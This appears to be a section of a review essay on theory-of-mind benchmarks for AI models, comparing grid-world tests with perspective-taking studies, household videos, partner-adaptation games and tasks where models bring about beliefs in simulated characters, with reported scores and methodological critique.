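A system that can work out what a triangle saw on a grid may not be able to do the same for people in a kitchen, and it may not use what it worked out when deciding what to do. The direct way to find out is to give the same models a grid test and a richer one and see whether those that do well on one also do well on the other. Few such comparisons exist, so most of the evidence comes from tests that add one thing a grid lacks, or from training a model on one test and giving it another.

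### What a view from above leaves out

In GridToM, the door determines whether the yellow agent can see the corridor. Ordinary perception is less clear-cut. In one story from *CoMMET*, a boy called Leo asks his mother for a red race car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot. She is close enough to hear him, but misses it because the shop is noisy. In another, leaves hide the biggest apple on a tree from Grandpa. When a child asks for the big apple, he picks the medium one, because it is the biggest he can see. Predicting his choice requires working out which apples he can see and then which of those he would take "the big apple" to mean.

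People also miss things in plain view. In the usual version of the story about Noor and the oat milk, her coworker swaps the milk while she is busy with another task, so she could miss the swap even while standing next to the jug. A triangle in a grid world can't be busy or look away, and it usually has no motive. A script moves white to the purple room, so an observer has no reason to wonder whether white is hiding from yellow or looking for something.

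A system could do well on a grid and still misjudge who noticed what in a real room. It might track beliefs correctly once someone told it who was looking where, but working out who saw what may well be the harder part, as it was for the networks in Standoff.

### How a scene looks from another position

A board seen from above also removes most of the difference between viewpoints. A red ball looks the same from every cell. In GridToM, the answer depends on whether the yellow agent saw the white agent leave, not on how the white agent looked from there, and it stays the same whichever way the yellow agent faces. Door-and-room tests of this kind test only level 1 perspective-taking, so even a perfect score is no evidence about level 2.

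Prunty and colleagues tested both levels with pictures of a room seen from above, with a person in it and a letter or numeral on the floor. They turned the person through a full circle. The person shares the viewer's perspective at 0° and has the opposite perspective at 180°. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025.

| Question | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
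|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person see the symbol? (level 1) | 99 | 81 | 83 | 98 |
| Which symbol does the person see? (level 2) | 45 | 28 | 32 | 57 |
| Which symbol does the person see on their left (or right)? (level 2) | 80 | 47 | 25 | 28 |

Level 1 success did not bring level 2 success with it, even in the same room with the same kind of symbol.

Egocentric bias, a tendency to report one's own view instead of the other person's, fits the level 2 errors of GPT-4o-mini but not those of o4-mini or GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini fell from 82% to 7% on the second question as the person turned away from the viewer's perspective. A model that reports its own view should do well when the two perspectives nearly coincide, but o4-mini got 45% there and GPT-4o 31%. GPT-4o improved to 54% when the person was facing the opposite way. Perhaps these models sometimes turn the symbol over whether or not the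 viewpoint requires it. Earlier work found that step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4o only at 180°, which suggests a rule such as "swap left and right if the figure faces me" that doesn't help when the person is facing sideways.

The largest level 2 study covers only the 180° case. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced FlipSet in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*. A toy monkey sits on the far side of a card printed with a short string such as "81", and the model has to choose what the monkey sees. The options are the string turned upside down ("18"), the string as the camera sees it ("81"), a lookalike ("78") and an unrelated string ("87"). There are 28 strings, each with the options in 12 different orders.

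Of 103 publicly available models, 91.3% scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The average score was 9%, and the best was 33.9%. Models answered from the camera's view in 75.88% of all answers, which is about 83% of the errors. (The paper's introduction gives 75.88% as the share of errors, but the breakdown in its results adds up only if it is the share of all answers.) The models had between 1 and 90 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

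Wang and colleagues also tested 24 of the models on each part of the task separately. The models recognised that the monkey's view differed from the camera's 90.4% of the time, but rotated a string correctly only 26.1% of the time, and scored 10.3% on the full task. The researchers conclude that models have both skills but cannot combine them. This seems wrong for the average model, whose rotation score was barely above guessing. A few stronger models provide better evidence for the conclusion. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, always recognised that the views differed and rotated correctly 50.5% of the time, yet scored only 33.9% on the full task.

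The answer key also does not fit the scene as Wang and colleagues describe it, with the card upright and the monkey facing its back. The monkey would see a blank surface, or a mirror image if the card were see-through. The mirror image of "pond" looks like "bnoq", but the answer key has "puod", which is the string turned upside down. That answer would be right for a card lying flat between two viewers. If the string were printed on both sides, the "egocentric" answer would be correct. Some of the models' errors may therefore be due to reasonable uncertainty about what the picture shows. This objection is much weaker if people reliably choose the upside-down string when they see the same pictures.

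A grid can also test level 2. Prunty and colleagues' second test uses a four-by-four set of shelves with a "director" standing behind it. Some compartments have solid backs that hide their contents from him. He might ask for the rightmost blue item from his point of view, and the model has to ignore what he cannot see (level 1) and reverse left and right (level 2). In some trials he says "from your point of view" instead, so a model that always reverses will fail. The models had particular trouble with left and right from the director's side. They showed the same pattern, though with higher overall accuracy, when the researchers drew the shelves in text characters, so reading the picture was only part of the difficulty.

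A tester could add a similar question to GridToM by asking whether a door is on yellow's left or right, with yellow facing each of the four directions. Always swapping the viewer's left and right would work only when yellow faced down the board.

### Training on one test and taking another

If a test measures a general ability, a model that improves through training on it should also improve on other tests of that ability. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, checked this with written stories and conversations. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on every combination of three datasets (Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM), rewarding correct answers. They then tested it on OpenToM, a set of stories it had not trained on.

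The trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM. The untrained model had already scored 59.2% when told to reason step by step. On the sets used for training, the gains were large. The accuracy of the model trained on Hi-ToM alone, which saw no fourth-order questions during training, changed as follows:

| Order of belief | Before training, reasoning step by step | After training on orders one to three |
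|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Second | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Third | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Fourth | 34.2% | 94.2% |

The last row is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, because the trained model did better as the questions got harder. A system that works through each person's belief in turn would be unlikely to improve this way. The pattern would fit a model that had found the Hi-ToM shortcut of naming the object's location when the outermost agent left, since that rule works best on higher-order questions.

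The paper tested one model with 900 training questions per set, which is too little to support the claim in its title. All three training sets are also among the four in which Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts. When they trained a model of the same size on sets where they had found no shortcuts, reinforcement learning with written reasoning did improve performance on other sets. The training material may matter more than the size of the model. If so, GridToM would be poor training material as it stands, because of the door rule.

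*MindZero* reports results in both a grid world and a household, so it is the obvious place to look for transfer from one to the other. Its training method needs no labels for what people are thinking. The model watches someone act, proposes several possible goals with a probability for each, and earns a reward if those goals make the person's actions likely. *MindZero* also tests whether a helper guided by the trained model can help the person finish a task faster.

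*MindZero* uses separate models for the grid and household settings. The grid models take in pictures, and a planning program calculated their rewards. The household models take in only text, and a language model estimated their rewards. *MindZero* therefore shows that one method works in both settings, but does not measure whether anything learned on the grid is useful in the household. It does test generalisation within the household setting, to new apartments and to 12 human participants. With the participants, help from a trained 4-billion-parameter model sped up the tasks by 19.7%, compared with 2.6% for the same model before training.

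The large models are more revealing here, because they had no special training in either setting:

| Helper's model | Speed-up in the grid | Speed-up in the household |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| *MindZero*, best trained model in each setting | 24.5% | 19.1% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini were better helpers in the household setting than in the grid, although the grid results alone would have suggested that they would be useless in the household. In the grid, their guesses about the person's goal kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up. The two settings differ in more than the richness of the scene, because the household helper used a planner designed to cope with uncertain guesses and the models received descriptions in text.

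### Recent scores on household videos

Models have improved quickly on simulated household videos. Liao and colleagues report results for GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, without an added reasoning framework. The table compares these with human scores and includes GPT-5.4's result on the illustrated stories of *CoMMET*, where a model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question about it correctly.

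| Test | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| *MMToM-QA*, beliefs | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| *MMToM-QA*, goals | 49.7% | 88.5% |
| MuMA-ToM, beliefs | 89.7% | 98.9% |
| MuMA-ToM, social goals | 84.7% | 94.4% |
| MuMA-ToM, beliefs about another person's goal | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| *CoMMET*, stories with pictures | 88.0% | 81.0% |

The first two rows matter most for grid tests. On the same set of videos, GPT-5.4 matched people on beliefs but did no better than guessing on goals. A test that covers only beliefs, as GridToM does, would not have revealed the weakness on goals. But GPT-5.4's score on goals rose to 91.3% when Liao and colleagues gave it a structured record of what each person had seen, heard and done, along with a procedure for weighing that evidence.

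Filmed material still looks harder, since Gemini 3 Flash scored well below people on *EgoToM*'s belief questions. However, these figures cannot reliably show how difficulty changes from grids to films, because each test has its own models, questions and number of answer options. Li and colleagues tested GridToM on older systems, so its scores cannot be compared with those of GPT-5.4.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

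In all of these question tests, the model says what someone thinks or wants, and nothing depends on what it does next. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, and distinguish it from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Testers usually assume that a person who can predict a partner will use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption is unsafe for language models.

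Their simplest example is Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner who plays the same move for 100 rounds. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure adaptation by regret, the gap between the best possible reward *r*\*ₜ in each round and the reward *r*ₜ that the model actually got:

regret per round = (1/100) Σₜ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

A player who chooses all three moves equally often breaks even on average, which gives a regret of 1. The researchers also asked each model to predict the partner's move, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had responded sensibly to its own predictions.

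| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that keeps a table of past moves | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted its partner's moves well but played almost as if it couldn't. Better predictions would not have solved the problem, since a later model, Llama 3 70B, still had a regret of 0.24 when the researchers told it the partner's next move. The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason before answering, predicted badly but played almost perfectly, though not against every partner. Its regret was 0.91 against one whose moves depended on the model's own previous moves.

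The models that mixed their moves evenly used a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Riemer and colleagues accept that this is sensible when all the players are AI systems trying to win, but an assistant has to deal with the particular person in front of it. A more serious difficulty is that the simple program also does very well, though it only counts moves and has no representation of what its partner wants or believes. Riemer and colleagues are content with this because they define theory of mind by what it achieves. But if theory of mind means attributing mental states, adapting well to a partner is no better proof of it than answering questions about one well.

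These models are all old now, and the game has no hidden information, so it cannot test for false beliefs about where something is. The results still show that a model can be good at prediction and bad at action, or the reverse.

### Bringing about a belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) presents a test closer to the Sally-Anne task, called NCP-ExploreToM, set in a text world of rooms, containers, objects and characters. The model must bring about a given set of beliefs by moving characters and objects, without using verbal persuasion. Suppose the goal is for Liam to believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model can send Liam to the kitchen while the machine is there, take him out and then move the machine to the lobby. The order matters because Liam never forms the belief if the machine is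 moved first, and he sees it being moved if the model leaves him in the kitchen.

The beliefs can be true or false, first-order or second-order, and each task combines up to three goals. Slater and colleagues set 120 combinations in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, making 600 tasks. They tested six models and 40 people, who each did 15 tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to beat the people. The comparison doesn't clearly favor either side, because the people used a click-and-drag display while the models worked in text, and the researchers had excluded anyone who failed two easy practice tasks.

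For the 440 tasks involving false beliefs, Slater and colleagues also wrote a question version. The model reads a story in which the same beliefs come about and has to answer a question on each part of the goal, with no mistakes. Their item-by-item counts give these percentages for the four stronger models:

| Model | Passed the questions | Succeeded by acting | Acting, where it had passed the questions | Acting, where it had failed them |
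|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 | 35.7 | 22.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 | 37.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 | 51.5 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 81.7 | 72.5 |

The models rank in exactly the opposite order on the questions and in action. Their question scores differ only slightly, so the reversal may be partly luck, but a tester could not have predicted from those scores that GPT-5 would succeed more than twice as often as Gemini in action. GPT-5's answers on a particular task also reveal little about whether it will succeed at that task. It achieved the goal in 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had failed.

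Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 differs, but suggest that training models as agents may help them with tasks where they have to act. The two versions also require somewhat different things, since a model that acts can choose a simple way to produce a belief, while a model that answers questions has to follow whatever story it is given.

Every model and the human group did better at producing true beliefs than false ones. GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern on GridToM with text, where it did far better on false beliefs. The tasks are hard for different reasons. To give someone a false belief, the model has to control what that person misses, while a true belief only requires showing them the facts.

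NCP-ExploreToM has no map or lines of sight, and its characters go wherever the model sends them. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) places models in a simulated three-dimensional household where they have to cooperate. Each agent can enter only some rooms, knows things the others don't and can send only a few messages. An agent might have to open a fridge and make sure a partner in another room knows it is open. Afterwards, the researchers ask each agent what the others know.

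On the harder half of the tasks, none of seven recent models completed any task in all three attempts, while they answered an average of 45% of the belief questions correctly. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because only the task score requires three successes in a row. In single attempts, the models completed about 5% of the tasks on average. The low action scores also partly reflect how the hard tasks were made. The researchers used a program to write them, and most of the examples they gave it were tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3.2 were also among the seven models tested. On the standard half, where this selection was weaker, Gemini Pro completed 39.2% of the tasks and answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both.

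The common claim that models can say what others believe but cannot act on it is therefore too simple. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) start from that claim and train small models to write a rule linking belief to action before they answer, such as "if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte". This raised average accuracy on four sets of stories to 74.2%, from 67.0% with free-form reasoning. But the reward did not measure whether the rule was right, and the models only answered questions and did not have to act. Oh and colleagues warn that the gains may not extend to more natural settings.

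Grading actions is also harder than grading answers. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows a model a simulated home in which, for example, someone returns to look for an object that has been moved. The model has to notice the mistaken belief and write out a sequence of actions to help. GPT-4o's accuracy on the actions was 2.91%. A score like this is difficult to compare with a score on choosing between two rooms, because there are usually several good ways to help someone find a lost object.

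### When failure on a simple test is informative

Slater and colleagues defend simple tests as a starting point. A tester begins with a controlled task and adds one demand at a time, and can then tell which addition caused a failure. Starting with a realistic task makes the result more relevant but much harder to explain. A related defence is that failure on a grid is informative even though success proves little, because a system that cannot keep track of two triangles and a door will surely not be able to keep track of a family in a kitchen.

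This argument holds only if the simple test demands nothing that the richer scene does not. Grids often fail this condition because they add demands of their own, such as working out which way a triangle points, which a kitchen scene would not require. In a pilot, Prunty and colleagues found that models struggled to tell which way a person seen from above was facing, so the researchers had to add an arrow to the pictures.

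Failing a test is weaker evidence that a model cannot track beliefs when the board is hard to read. Suppose half of a group of models can track beliefs, and the other half cannot and fail the test 90% of the time. If the capable models fail only 5% of the time, because they sometimes misread the board, about 95% of the failures come from models that lack the ability. If a board that is hard to read makes the capable models fail 60% of the time, that share falls to 60%.

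Before accepting a task, *EnactToM* gave the agents all the private information and discarded the task if they still failed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible to complete even with full information. A grid test could do the same by stating what the yellow agent saw and believed, and keeping only the scenes in which the model then picked the right room.

Richer scenes also often provide extra clues, which the argument assumes they don't. A person who wrongly believes the milk is in the fridge walks to the fridge, looks inside and frowns. In *MindPower*, the search is a clue that someone is mistaken. A model that failed on silent triangles might succeed with people because their behavior reveals so much about what they believe.

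GPT-4o's failure on GridToM's true-belief scenes with text is fairly good evidence that it has trouble using information about what someone saw. Its failure with video alone is much weaker evidence of this. Neither result shows how it would have done in a household.

A tester could check whether grid results carry over by staging the same events on a flat board and in a three-dimensional household simulator, with the same rooms, doors, movements, questions and correct answers. If a model passed the grid version and failed the household one, the difference would have to come from how the scene looked. Replacing the final question with a task, such as fetching the object that the yellow agent is about to look for in the wrong place, would show whether the model could also act on its answer.
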